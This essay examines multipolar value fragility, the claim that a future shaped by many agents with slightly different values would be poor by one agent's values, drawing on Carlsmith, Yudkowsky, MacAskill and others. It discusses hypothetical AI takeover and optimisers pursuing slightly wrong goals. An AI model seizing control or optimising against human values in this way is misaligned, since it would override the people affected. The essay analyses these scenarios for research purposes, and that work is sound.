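# Multipolar value fragility: whether a future shaped by many agents with slightly different values would be poor by the lights of one of them

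## The claim and its two versions

Multipolar value fragility is the claim that if many powerful agents shape the long-run future, and each has values even slightly different from a given person's, that person should expect the future to be worth very little by her own standards. The agents might be people, institutions or AI systems. The claim grew out of the debate over advanced AI.

An older and better-known claim is that if a single superintelligent system took control of everything and pursued goals that were even slightly wrong, the future would lose nearly all its value. Many people worry much less about this when several agents with different values hold each other in check, but it isn't obvious why they should. If none of those agents wants quite what a particular person wants, having several of them doesn't by itself make the future better by her values.

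### The definition

Joe Carlsmith named and defined the claim in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, a post from August 2024. His definition involves an agent A and a large set of other agents, numbered 1 to n. All of them have values on reflection (roughly, the values they would hold after ideal thinking) that differ at least slightly. The claim is that if agents 1 to n optimise the future intensely for their own values, we should expect, by default, a future of very low value by A's values on reflection.

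A judges this future but does not help shape it. The single-agent claim is that if B's values differ slightly from A's, we should expect a future optimised very intensely for B's values to be quite low in value by A's. It has the same form as the multi-agent claim, with one optimiser instead of n. Carlsmith does not quantify "quite low" or "very low".

His wording sets a minimum difference in values but no maximum. It therefore covers agents who care only about various kinds of office supplies, and few people would dispute that such agents would make a poor future. The claim is contentious when the differences are close to the minimum, for example when the agents are decent people, or AI systems that try to be helpful and honest but have slightly odd notions of both. The claim is also conditional, so someone can accept it and still doubt that many agents will hold power, or that they will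 optimise intensely if they do.

### The concepts it uses

An agent's *values on reflection* are the consistent values it would endorse after an idealised course of thinking and learning. Real agents are messier than that, and the idealisation is itself open to doubt. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) argues that nobody can forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. It also raises the problem of indeterminacy. If several equally good courses of reflection would leave A with different values, then A has no single standard by which to judge a future. In the 2024 post, Carlsmith calls the problems reasonably serious and mostly sets them aside, but suggests avoiding them by defining fragility for any two value systems, reflective or not. However, a value system that contradicts itself may not give an optimiser a definite goal.

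An agent's *utility function* assigns a number to every possible future, with higher numbers for the futures the agent prefers. Much of the argument assumes that powerful agents have such functions and maximise them. Carlsmith treats this assumption as a hypothesis that still needs support. For instance, moral rules that forbid an act whatever its results are hard to express as a utility function.

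With a utility function in hand we can say how good a future is by A's values. Write U for A's utility function. The *score* of a future f is then

score(f) = U(f) / U(best feasible future),

where U is zero for a future that contains nothing A cares about in either direction. The best feasible future scores 1, and a future full of things A abhors scores below 0. The zero point has to be part of the definition. A utility function ordinarily fixes only the order of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so "a tenth as good" means nothing until someone says what counts as worth nothing.

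*Extreme optimisation* is search thorough enough to reach the unusual outcomes on which agents with similar values disagree. Take a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, and an average utilitarian, who wants the most wellbeing per person. Both would cure a painful disease, and they would mostly agree on other ordinary choices. Now suppose the only feasible futures are a million lives at wellbeing 100 and a trillion lives at wellbeing 10 (the numbers are invented). The average utilitarian picks the million lives, which have a total wellbeing of 10^8, or 0.001% of the 10^13 in the other future. The total utilitarian picks the trillion lives, which have 10% of the average wellbeing in the other future. The two now disagree because the range of options has grown, even though their values haven't changed. The example also shows that fragility can be more severe for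 one party than for the other.

Part of the gap in that example arises because the two value systems differ in how much value they place on extra resources. Under *linear values*, twice the resources, well used, are worth twice as much. Total utilitarianism is roughly linear, and so is the wish to make as many paperclips as possible. *Satiable values* can be almost fully met with a small amount of resources. An extreme case is the wish that at least one paperclip should exist. Someone with that wish would be perfectly content in the paperclip maximiser's ideal future, though not the other way round. Carlsmith describes a less extreme agent that gets 99% of its available utility from a very small amount of resources and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1%.

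Finally, a *multipolar future* is one in which many agents with different values hold lasting power and none controls the rest. In a unipolar future, one agent controls everything. The definition requires lasting power because a world can change from one to the other.

### With and without a share of the power

In Carlsmith's definition, none of the agents who shape the future has exactly A's values. This is the *no-share version* of the claim. He states the condition explicitly because the natural first reply is that, with many agents around, one of them may well want just what A wants. Carlsmith answers that the claim's conditions would then not be met, which wouldn't make the claim false. He also thinks such a match plausibly remains quite unlikely, since it has to be exact.

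The *some-share version* drops that condition. Here A, or someone with A's exact values, holds part of the power, and the claim is that the future still scores very low by A's values. This claim is stronger because it predicts the same bad result from a better starting position.

A little arithmetic shows why an argument for one version can fail to support the other. Suppose that A's values are linear, that A controls a share s of all resources and uses it well, and that the other agents use the rest separately. Let v be the score A would give to a future in which the others had everything. Then A's score for the actual future is

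s + (1 − s)v.

In the no-share version, s is zero, so the score is v, which depends on the other agents' values and on what their optimisation happens to yield for A. A defender of the claim has to show that strongly optimising for slightly different values yields little that A values. In the some-share version, A's own share also adds to the score. If A holds a tenth of the resources and v is 2%, the score is 11.8%, most of it from A's own tenth. To show that the score is very low, the defender must also show that the share is tiny, as it would be if A were one of a million equals, or that A will lose it or have to use it for defence.

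For satiable values the formula doesn't apply, and the some-share version looks much weaker, because one part in a million of a very large universe may be all that A needs. The defender can then appeal to little except theft, war and threats, which have nothing to do with whether values are fragile.

The some-share version doesn't seem to follow just from the fact that each new powerful agent with other values reduces A's share. A reader replying to Carlsmith pointed out that, by the same reasoning, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us by our own selfish values, because each new person slightly dilutes everyone else's relative power. The reader doubted that an Earth of 800 million people would be selfishly better to live on than an Earth of 8 billion. This objection seems right to me, though its force depends on the setting. People today add to the stock of things there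 are to share, but among agents with mature technology and a fixed supply of matter and energy, a new claimant might add much less.

Work on how good the future could be often tacitly relies on the some-share version. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) examines the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids catastrophe. Its sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), restates the conclusion that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value unless people make serious, coordinated efforts. It then warns against inferring that a mostly great future is very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. This comparison works when somebody with influence is aiming at the right target. In the no-share version, nobody aims at A's target, so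 A has to hope that it lies close to the others' targets.

### Two neighbouring claims

Carlsmith separates value fragility from extremely non-convergent reflection, his name for the claim that two agents with slightly different psychological profiles (their current desires, preferences and moral convictions) will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might reach the same values on reflection, even if any two value systems that did differ would lead to very different futures. Or people might end up with slightly different values that recommend much the same future, even under extreme optimisation. Both claims must be true for it to follow that a person should expect little from the ideal future of someone much like her, a result Carlsmith calls real-world divergence. His best guess is that the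 claim about reflection is false.

The other neighbouring claim is that competition between powerful agents makes the future worse by every agent's values. Rivals may neglect safety in a race, or waste resources on weapons that all of them would prefer not to build. Multipolar value fragility could be true without any of this, in a peaceful world where agents 1 to n each get all they could reasonably hope for and only A finds almost nothing to like. Competition could also ruin a future even if value were not fragile at all.

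Questions about safety fall outside the claim for a similar reason. The draft paper *the polarity problem* suggests that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer for humanity than unipolar ones. Even if so, a multipolar future could still be poor by a particular person's values.

### How the claim arose

The single-agent worry goes back to the essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that a future which does not inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth, and that losing one component, such as our dislike of endless repetition, could be enough to ruin it. He contrasted human values with everything else. As Carlsmith notes, the essay leaves it unclear whether this loss of value requires extreme optimisation.

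Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks why the argument for fragility should not also apply to differences between humans. As he reconstructs it, the argument sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ. Classical utilitarians, for example, might split on reflection into factions with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, and each faction would then regard the others much as humans regard a paperclip maximiser. If the reasoning is taken to its end, each person should trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even her own later self. Carlsmith does not hold this extreme view or ascribe it to Yudkowsky, and he expects that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. But he argues that the premises tend toward the extreme view unless someone qualifies them.

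The same essay contains an early form of the multipolar claim. Carlsmith suggests that the trouble may lie less in anyone's values than in the idea of any agent becoming dictator of the universe. But he warns that an ecosystem of AI systems with different values and no dictator, which some people predict in reply to Yudkowsky, may be hardly better than a monoculture if one system wants staples and another thumb-tacks. He concludes that goodness will need some strength even in a multipolar world, at least enough to protect itself. In the terms used above, he is warning against relying on a future in which good values have no share.

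Seven months later he stated the worry in general form, with A and agents 1 to n, but neither asserted nor rejected it. He reported that people often find the multipolar claim much less plausible than the single-agent one. He said he did not yet see a very strong story about why, and invited readers to supply one.

### From one agent to many

The multipolar claim does not logically follow from the single-agent claim, which does not cover what happens when several optimisers share a universe. Carlsmith describes two ways to fill the gap. The agents might divide the resources, and each would then optimise its own portion as intensely as a single agent would have optimised the whole. Or they might bargain and act as one merged agent, with a single utility function built from all of theirs. If that function also differs slightly from A's, the single-agent claim applies to it directly.

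Carlsmith takes neither picture for granted. He considers it an open question whether agents who continue to share power would divide the universe and keep to their own parts, and the prediction that they would merge needs its own evidence. Both arguments also rely on the single-agent claim, so neither is sounder than that claim.

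## Value fragility with a single optimiser

The single-agent claim concerns a future that B alone optimises and A judges. Its supporters rely on a few vivid examples and an abstract argument about very thorough search. Carlsmith thinks neither is yet enough for us to determine when value is fragile.

The abstract argument goes like this:

1. B's values differ at least slightly from A's.
2. B searches an enormous range of possible futures and brings about the one that is best by its own values.
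3. Over so large a range, the fact that a future is best by B's values says almost nothing about how good it is by A's.
4. A random possible future is worth next to nothing to A.
5. So A should expect the future that B chooses to be worth next to nothing.

Most people will accept that a random arrangement of matter and energy is worthless, or close to it. The doubtful step is that B's ranking of futures stops being evidence about A's. When two people agree about nearly everything, one's preferences are usually good evidence about the other's, and the argument is incomplete without a reason why this would fail.

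### Values with one part missing

Yudkowsky argued from examples, and Carlsmith picks out three, each a value system like ours with one part removed. Without boredom, an optimiser might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Without a concern for contact with reality, it might put everyone into experience machines, where people feel they are living rich lives but nothing they seem to do really happens. Without a concern for consciousness, it could build a thriving civilisation with no conscious beings in it. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such loss would be fatal, but not that every one would.

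Losing one part of a set of values can remove nearly all the value of the outcome, partly because resources have competing uses. If B's utility function leaves something out, B will put no matter or energy into it when they could be used for anything else, which is nearly always the case. For example, if conscious minds need slightly more computation than unconscious ones that do the same work, an optimiser indifferent to consciousness would build the unconscious ones.

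The answer also depends on how A's values combine. If consciousness were one of five equal goods and A added them up, a future without it would lose a fifth of its value to her. But many people don't seem to add their values in this way. Friendship, art and achievement lose most of their value if nobody experiences them.

Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that the examples involve rather specific kinds of slight difference. Each example deletes a whole component of value. The differences between two actual people are often milder. One may care more about novelty and the other about comfort, but neither gives novelty zero weight or would choose to relive a single afternoon for ever. The examples show that some small-sounding changes would be ruinous, but not whether most would be.

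Yudkowsky sometimes made the more general claim, writing that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. That may well be true of random mutations, since a random change to a computer program tends to break it. It is much less clear that two people's ideas of happiness, or a person's and an AI system's, differ in anything like this way. Whether two ideas are only "slightly different" also depends on how the difference is measured, and different measures can give opposite answers. For example, two notions of happiness that sound almost the same in English might be far apart in an AI system's internal representation.

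Whether these examples are bad futures also depends on who is judging. Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including friends of his, would happily accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or life in an experience machine. By their standards, these futures lose little or nothing. If they would keep these views on reflection, then on Yudkowsky's account they are in effect paperclip maximisers relative to him.

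### Agreement that fails at the extremes

The more general argument is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. In a much-repeated story, Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails was a fair guide to useful output until the factories tried to maximise it. *Extremal Goodhart* is the variant in which two measures agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones.

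Carlsmith applies this to utility functions. A's and B's may correlate well within a restricted set of futures, such as those people can bring about today. An extreme optimiser searches much harder through a much larger set, where the correlation breaks down. Learning that a future is the best by B's values then gives A no information about how good it is by her own, so she should expect it to be about as good as a random one.

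The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it makes no difference which line you take, but after that the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because people tested all of them against the same familiar cases. Alexander suggests that, if followed far enough, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

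Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more sober example, based on the three main philosophical theories of what makes a life go well: good experiences, getting what you want, or a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. At present, the choice of theory makes little difference to how to help people, because money, education and health tend to promote all of these things together. A civilisation that could design new kinds of beings could supply any one without the others. It could fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy or growth. People who accept the list theory might think this future had lost almost everything of value. People who value only good experiences might say the same of a future rich in friendship and achievement, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

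These examples make it plausible that similar values diverge under extreme optimisation. But they don't show that the correlation falls nearly to zero, which the argument requires.

How good B's chosen future is for A depends on the pattern of B's errors. Suppose B's utility for each future is A's utility plus an error that is independent of A's utility. If enormous errors are much more common than enormously good futures, B will probably rank a future highest because of its error, and that future's value to A will be about average. If very good futures are more common than very large errors, A does better the harder B searches. A can also keep doing better when both are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution. The model shows that intense search for a flawed target does not have to produce a worthless future, though real disagreements about value may not be independent of A's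 utility.

A related result concerns reward functions, the formulas that engineers use to score a learning system's behaviour. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected score while lowering the expected true reward. This gives some formal support to Yudkowsky's worry about missing parts. However, the result establishes only that the true reward can fall, and the fall could be as small as 1%. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument from extremal Goodhart is not airtight and needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

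### How large the disagreement has to be

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 post offered a simple bound that helps with this. Write U for A's utility function and U′ for B's, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε on any feasible future. Let a be A's best feasible future and b the one that B chooses. Then

U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at b;

U′(b) ≥ U′(a), because b is the best future by B's values;

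U′(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at a.

Together these give U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2ε. Handing the future to B costs A at most 2ε, however intensely B optimises.

A's score for B's future is at least 1 − 2ε/U(a), so it can fall below 10% only if ε is more than 45% of U(a). B's valuation of at least one feasible future must then differ from A's by nearly half of the most A could hope for. Utility functions have no natural units, so we can rescale B's to match A's as closely as possible before measuring ε. The commenter concluded that Goodhart problems come from bad generalisation. An approximation does little harm if it stays close everywhere, but it goes wrong when it is accurate in familiar cases and wildly inaccurate elsewhere.

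A difference in values can be slight to describe but large in size, as an invented example shows. A can put resources to many uses. The best of them, X, is worth 10 per unit to her, Y is worth 9, and W is worth only 0.01. The table shows three possible versions of B, each of which controls all the resources and agrees with A about everything except the difference listed.

| How B differs from A | What B does | Largest disagreement per unit | A's score |
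|---|---|---|---|
| Values W at 11 | Puts everything into W | 10.99 | 0.1% |
| Values X at 9 and Y at 10 | Puts everything into Y | 1 | 90% |
| Values W at 9.9 | Puts everything into X | 9.89 | 100% |

The B who values W at 11 could agree with A about a thousand other uses and still ruin the future for her, because B puts all the resources into W. If nobody yet knows how to produce W, this B behaves exactly as A would, so A can't find the problem by watching B. The B who swaps X and Y disagrees with A about two uses, but A still gets 90% of the value she could have had. The bound guarantees her at least 80% in this case.

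The B that values W at 9.9 is almost as wrong about W as the B that values it at 11, but A loses nothing because this B still prefers X. If its valuation rose to 10.1, A's score would drop from 100% to 0.1%. The two versions of B, at 9.9 and at 10.1, are close to each other, and each would give the other's future a score of about 99%. Both are far from A, so the drop in A's score is not the extreme fragility it appears to be.

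The single-agent claim is false if "slightly different" means that two agents assign nearly the same value to every feasible future. It can still be true if the phrase means that the difference between their values can be described briefly, or that the agents nearly agree about every future anyone has considered so far. Carlsmith's definition leaves open which meaning applies, and people who disagree about fragility may often have different ones in mind.

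A defender of the claim can reply that requiring one large disagreement is a weak condition, because the range of feasible futures is vast. B also searches for futures that it rates very highly, and a future that B overrates is more likely to come top than one it rates correctly. This seems to be the best way to understand extremal Goodhart. The defender still has to show that errors of the required size exist for the values in question, and the examples show this only for particular pairs of values.

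### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain differently how a future could lose so much value through one flaw. They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, on an Earth that is once again a natural paradise. They then list ways this world might still go badly wrong. Its citizens might treat conscious digital beings as property, for example, or adopt a mistaken view of wellbeing, and they might never notice. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong.

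To represent this, they suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several roughly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Compare two futures with five factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every factor is 0.8, the value is 0.8^5, or about 33% of the maximum. If four factors are 1 and the other is 0.01, the value is 1% of the maximum, although the two futures would be almost equally good if the factors were added instead of multiplied.

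In the toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean value of a future is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

They support the product form with an analogy to individual lives. Someone with good health, close relationships and plenty of money may still have a life much closer to ordinary than to the best if she has severe depression. The analogy is reasonable, but the numbers depend heavily on how much each factor is likely to vary. If we draw ten factors from between 0.9 and 1 instead, the mean value is about 60%.

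The toy model also draws futures at random, whereas B chooses one. Suppose A's value is a product of five factors, and B cares about four of them just as A does but ignores the fifth. If the fifth factor doesn't compete with the others for resources, it may take any value, and A can expect a score of about a half. If it does compete, B will cut it to the minimum, and A's score may be close to zero. The product form therefore makes Yudkowsky's examples much stronger, provided the neglected factor uses something B wants for another purpose.

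Moorhouse and MacAskill make a separate argument about linear values. If values are linear, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. They think it very plausible that only a tiny share of possible arrangements would be even half as efficient. They mention as evidence a preliminary survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half rated the first at least twice as intense as the second.

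Answers of this kind are a weak guide to what advanced technology could produce. Even if the conclusion is right, it supports only the premise that a random future is worth little to A. It doesn't support the premise that B's choice is no better for A than a random one, since someone with values similar to A's may be looking for nearly the same arrangement.

Carl Shulman, who also writes on the long-run future, commented on their series that if value is "hyper-fragile", meaning that it depends on a great many multiplied factors, most of those factors will still be wrong after any improvement. Making such a future ten times better might be comparatively easy, but it would only raise its value from, say, 10^−10 of the best possible to 10^−9. In a world where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining tend to get things right, success means achieving the best possible future. Shulman concludes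 that protecting these less fragile worlds from disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, matters much more than making small repairs to hyper-fragile ones.

MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He accepted the objection for a hundred factors but thought it might not hold for five. In the toy model, fixing one factor at its maximum doubles the mean value. With five factors the mean rises from 3% to 6%, but with a hundred it starts at about 8 × 10^−31, so doubling it makes almost no difference. MacAskill added that people could aim at worlds where all the factors but one are already right, or try to improve all the factors together. If the five factors are perfectly correlated, so that they always take the same value, the mean rises from 3% to about 17%, even though no factor is better on average.

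He also separated two reasons why a great future might be easy to reach. If the reason is that people would come to hold the best values and act on them, he thinks Shulman's argument works. But if the reason is only that the correct values are undemanding, we need a way to compare what is at stake if undemanding values are correct with what is at stake if demanding ones are. Scoring the best future as 100% in both cases assumes the result of that comparison.

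Their exchange is about where effort does the most good, so it doesn't count directly against fragility. But it does show how much depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows. There may not even be a correct number, because one could count health as a single factor or divide it into ten.

### Values that are less exposed

If A's values are satiable, a large enough future may satisfy her completely even if most of it is wasted by her standards. Suppose she values each unit of X at 10 and each unit of W at 0.01, and a total of 10 satisfies her completely. If B turns a million units of resources into W, the total by A's values is 10,000, which is a thousand times what she needs, so her score is 100%. But if W is worth nothing to her, her score is zero whether or not her values are satiable.

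Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible moral views are satiable in practice. Some views set an upper limit on the value of the universe as a whole. But the universe may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, in which case ours can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curve that flattens out is almost a straight line, so these views would behave like linear ones.

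Other views limit the value that our own civilisation can add, but they have trouble combining goods with bads. Suppose that goods and bads have separate limits, and that happy lives around a single star get halfway to the limit on goods. If the view treats goods and bads alike, one star's worth of suffering gets halfway to the limit on bads. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would then have to be almost entirely free of suffering to count as mostly great. A view that subtracts the bads from the goods before it applies the limit is easier to satisfy, but it oddly implies that a million galaxies of misery, offset by a million galaxies of joy, would become a mostly great future with the addition of one happy solar system.

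These are good reasons to doubt that the correct moral view is satiable. They matter less for the fragility claim, because that claim is about whatever values A would hold on reflection. People whose values on reflection are partly selfish or local might well be content with much less than a galaxy.

Values that are mainly about avoiding bads escape for a different reason. Someone whose chief aim is to prevent suffering would be fairly comfortable with a universe of paperclips, or staples, or bare rock. Extremal Goodhart itself suggests this, since it says only that B's future will be about as good as a random one, and random matter doesn't suffer. The result can also be one-sided. Negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, could accept an empty universe that classical utilitarians would regard as a nearly total loss. (For someone who values nothing positively, the best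 feasible future is worth zero at most, so the ratio that defines the score breaks down and we need some other measure of how far a future falls short.)

This comfort depends on what B wants. An optimiser that creates huge numbers of minds to do its work might cause immense suffering as a side effect. Even a rich and mostly happy civilisation might contain more suffering than a universe of rocks.

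### How hard B has to optimise

People who find the single-agent claim convincing are often thinking of paperclips, a case where B would not need to optimise very hard. Even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips produces little that humans value, and vice versa. Carlsmith objects that these goals are much more than slightly different, so the comparison makes fragility look more plausible than it should.

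Carlsmith suggests considering an AI system with slightly odd notions of helpfulness and honesty. If someone asked it to explain a diagnosis or plan a hospital rota, it would probably do much the same as a system with the right notions. At some level of power, and in some unusual settings, the two systems might act in radically different ways. Carlsmith considers it an open question how much optimisation this would take, and which differences in values would lead to it.

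The invented example roughly shows how the answer can vary. While W is out of reach, the B who values it at 11 serves A as well as she could herself. If B can convert at most 1% of the resources into W, and puts the rest into X, A's score is 99%. Her score falls to 0.1% only when B can convert everything. Because the same error does more harm when B can convert more of the resources, A should be able to tolerate less error in B's values as technology improves.

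Mature technology would make extreme optimisation possible, but agents who have it may not use it that way. The paperclip maximiser is assumed to have a single goal, to always have a use for more resources, and to care equally about all of time. A real agent might lack any of these features. It might accept limits on how it pursues its goals, or get nearly all it wants from a small part of what it controls. It might also care directly about how things go by A's values.

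More complicated values would not be enough by themselves. An agent that values many things may value none of the things A cares about, or may value some of them but get more utility from spending the same resources on others. Variety is not enough either. The digits of pi and random static never settle into a repeating pattern, but a universe full of either would be worth little to most people.

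A small body of research covers designs that would make even a very capable system optimise less hard. One proposal, the *quantiliser*, ranks the plans an agent might ordinarily try and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%, whereas a maximiser would pick the very best. If only one ordinary plan in a million leads to W, the chance of choosing it is at most one in 10,000. The method's safety depends on the list of ordinary plans, and the agent gives up the extra gain from the very best plan.

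Carlsmith raises the objection that it is hard to see why B would choose this kind of mildness, since a less optimised future is worse by B's own values. Uncertainty might give B a reason, because if B suspects that it has overrated something like W, it should trust its top-ranked plan least.

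## Whether reflection brings values together

Multipolar value fragility applies only if, on reflection, agents 1 to n would all have values that differ from A's. If enough reflection always led agents to the same values, the claim would apply to nobody, however bad a future built on slightly wrong values might be.

Carlsmith calls the opposing view *extremely non-convergent reflection*. On this view, even agents who start out only slightly different would differ somewhat after reflection. "Extremely" refers to how small a starting difference is enough to prevent full agreement, so the agents may still end up very close together.

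This view can be true while value fragility is false. Suppose two sisters reflect for as long as they like. One concludes that music is worth 10 per unit of resources and mathematics 9, and the other concludes the reverse. If every pair of people ends up like this, no two people fully agree even after reflection, but each sister would consider the other's ideal future 90% as good as her own.

The reverse is possible too. Suppose that all humans who reflect for long enough arrive at the same account of pleasure and want as much of it as possible. An AI system that starts from very different values arrives at a slightly different account, and its ideal future contains nothing that humans would count as pleasure. Value would then be fragile even though similar agents converge, and humans could trust each other with the future but could not trust the AI system with it.

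### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons not to expect much from this agreement. One is that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, including wellbeing under each of its rival theories. Two people might each list the improvements they want, starting with ending curable diseases and extreme poverty. Their lists could match for many items and then have nothing more in common.

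People also have reasons to conform, since unusual moral views make it harder to trade and cooperate and can invite coercion. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US federal government, reported a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agents with secure power would presumably feel less pressure to conform.

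Liberal and democratic values have spread widely over the last two centuries. Their spread may have depended on who won particular wars, or on economies that need educated workers, a need that advanced AI would remove. It may look like convergence on the truth to people who grew up with those values, since they will naturally see it as progress.

Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be near each other after ten metres, whatever their directions, but if their paths differ by even five degrees, they will be nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so our present agreement may only show that we are still near the start. Advanced technology would also let people redesign their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities, which could push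 their values further apart.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. The result is very different if good arguments pull people towards particular views. In a simple model, a person's view is a number that starts at 0 and changes at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 steps, the typical gap between two people's views is about 141. If a weak pull also moves each view a tenth of the way back to 0 before every random change, the typical gap settles at about 3.2. The pull keeps people's views close but not identical, and Carlsmith's definition requires only a slight difference.

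Even people who all accept hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters, would still have much to disagree about. Forethought calls these open choices "free parameters". Hedonists would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best (including many that nobody has yet had), and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Science might settle the question of efficiency once people had agreed on what to produce, but it may not help decide which experience is best.

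Views other than hedonism have more free parameters, such as how much pleasure should be given up for knowledge, or how quickly extra amounts of a good lose their value. Reflection adds others, because people must decide how much to trust their intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present views. If two people face twenty independent questions of this kind and have a 95% chance of agreeing on each, they have only a 36% chance of agreeing on all twenty. The questions may not be independent, though, as one good argument could settle several at once.

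### What metaethics implies

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers have something to converge on, and Forethought accepts that agreement is then more likely. But the true morality might strike most people as strange, even alien. They could come to believe it without caring, much as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. If agents share moral beliefs but not the motivation to act on them, they will still pursue different futures. Some philosophers think this can't happen, because a moral belief always brings some motivation with it. If so, people who suspected what they would learn might prefer not to find out.

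Anti-realists think there are no such independent truths. On the simplest version of this view, one outcome is morally better than another for a person if she prefers it. People's preferences differ, partly because each person cares more about her own hunger than a stranger's. A more refined version uses what people would prefer after ideal reflection. They might all agree if there were one correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts objective moral truths has little reason to believe in an objectively correct way to reflect. People who each reflect in the way they prefer are unlikely to all reach exactly the same values.

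### The case for convergence

Much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Other disagreements rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI advisers could resolve many disagreements of both kinds, and could show people where millions of years of reflection would take them from many starting points. Philosophers' failure to agree so far is weak evidence about what would happen with this much help. Forethought cites Nick Bostrom's view that even our most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of doing philosophy.

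*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* describes how reality can constrain people's views. A moral endpoint is a set of views that cannot be improved by its own standards. People who pay attention will abandon policies that fail, so a view based on a factual mistake is unlikely to be an endpoint. The Chinese government, for instance, has urged market reforms on Cuba.

Views also constrain one another. For example, Confucians use rites to improve people, and it would be hard to see why anyone needed them if human nature were already good. Believing in the rites is therefore a reason to agree with the Confucian philosopher Xunzi that human nature is bad. If facts and consistency settle enough questions, the remaining differences might matter no more than the colours of a flag. The essay's author still doubts that there is only one endpoint. A negative utilitarian who wants an empty universe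 and someone who wants it full of happy life may both be consistent, and there may be no argument that would change either one's mind.

If goodness is a quality of experience that a mind notices by having the experience, convergence might extend well beyond humans, because anyone who had the best experiences would tend to value them. Forethought sees some merit in this view but says nobody should be confident of it. It also doubts the common belief that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. If people must converge on a very specific set of values, their shared human preferences are too vague to guide them all to it. Something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, would probably have to guide them, and it could also persuade other minds. This reasoning seems right if people have to agree exactly, but if rough agreement is enough, a shared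 human nature may help a lot.

Powerful agents could also become more alike without any of them changing their minds. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so in time they might control most resources. But patience is compatible with almost any aim, and this process would favor both someone saving to help others and someone saving to build shrines to himself.

All of this makes it plausible that reflection would bring many agents' values close together, but much less plausible that it would make them agree exactly. The premise that their values differ at least slightly is therefore probably true, though the size of the differences is much harder to predict.

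### The hope of an exact match

If there are enough agents, one of them may seem bound to have exactly A's values. Carlsmith notes that such a match wouldn't refute the claim, but A would still want to know how likely it is.

Suppose that each agent independently has a probability p of matching A. The probability that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a million, this is about 0.1% for a thousand agents and more than 99.99% for ten million. But if all the agents have equal power, the expected share of power held by those who match A is p, however many agents there are. Among ten million agents, A can expect about ten matches, who together hold a millionth of the power. That might be enough for her if her values are satiable, but it is almost nothing if they are linear.

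The probability p may also be far smaller than one in a million. If values include precise quantities, such as how much pleasure a given amount of knowledge is worth, an exact match is almost impossible and A can hope only for a near one. Similar agents also don't give her independent chances of a match. A million copies of one AI system give her only one chance, unless their values change after copying.

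### How alike AI systems are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, offer some evidence of how similar a population of AI agents might be. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 of them choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". From the choices they estimated a utility function for each model. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies normally around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

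P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To compare two models they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.

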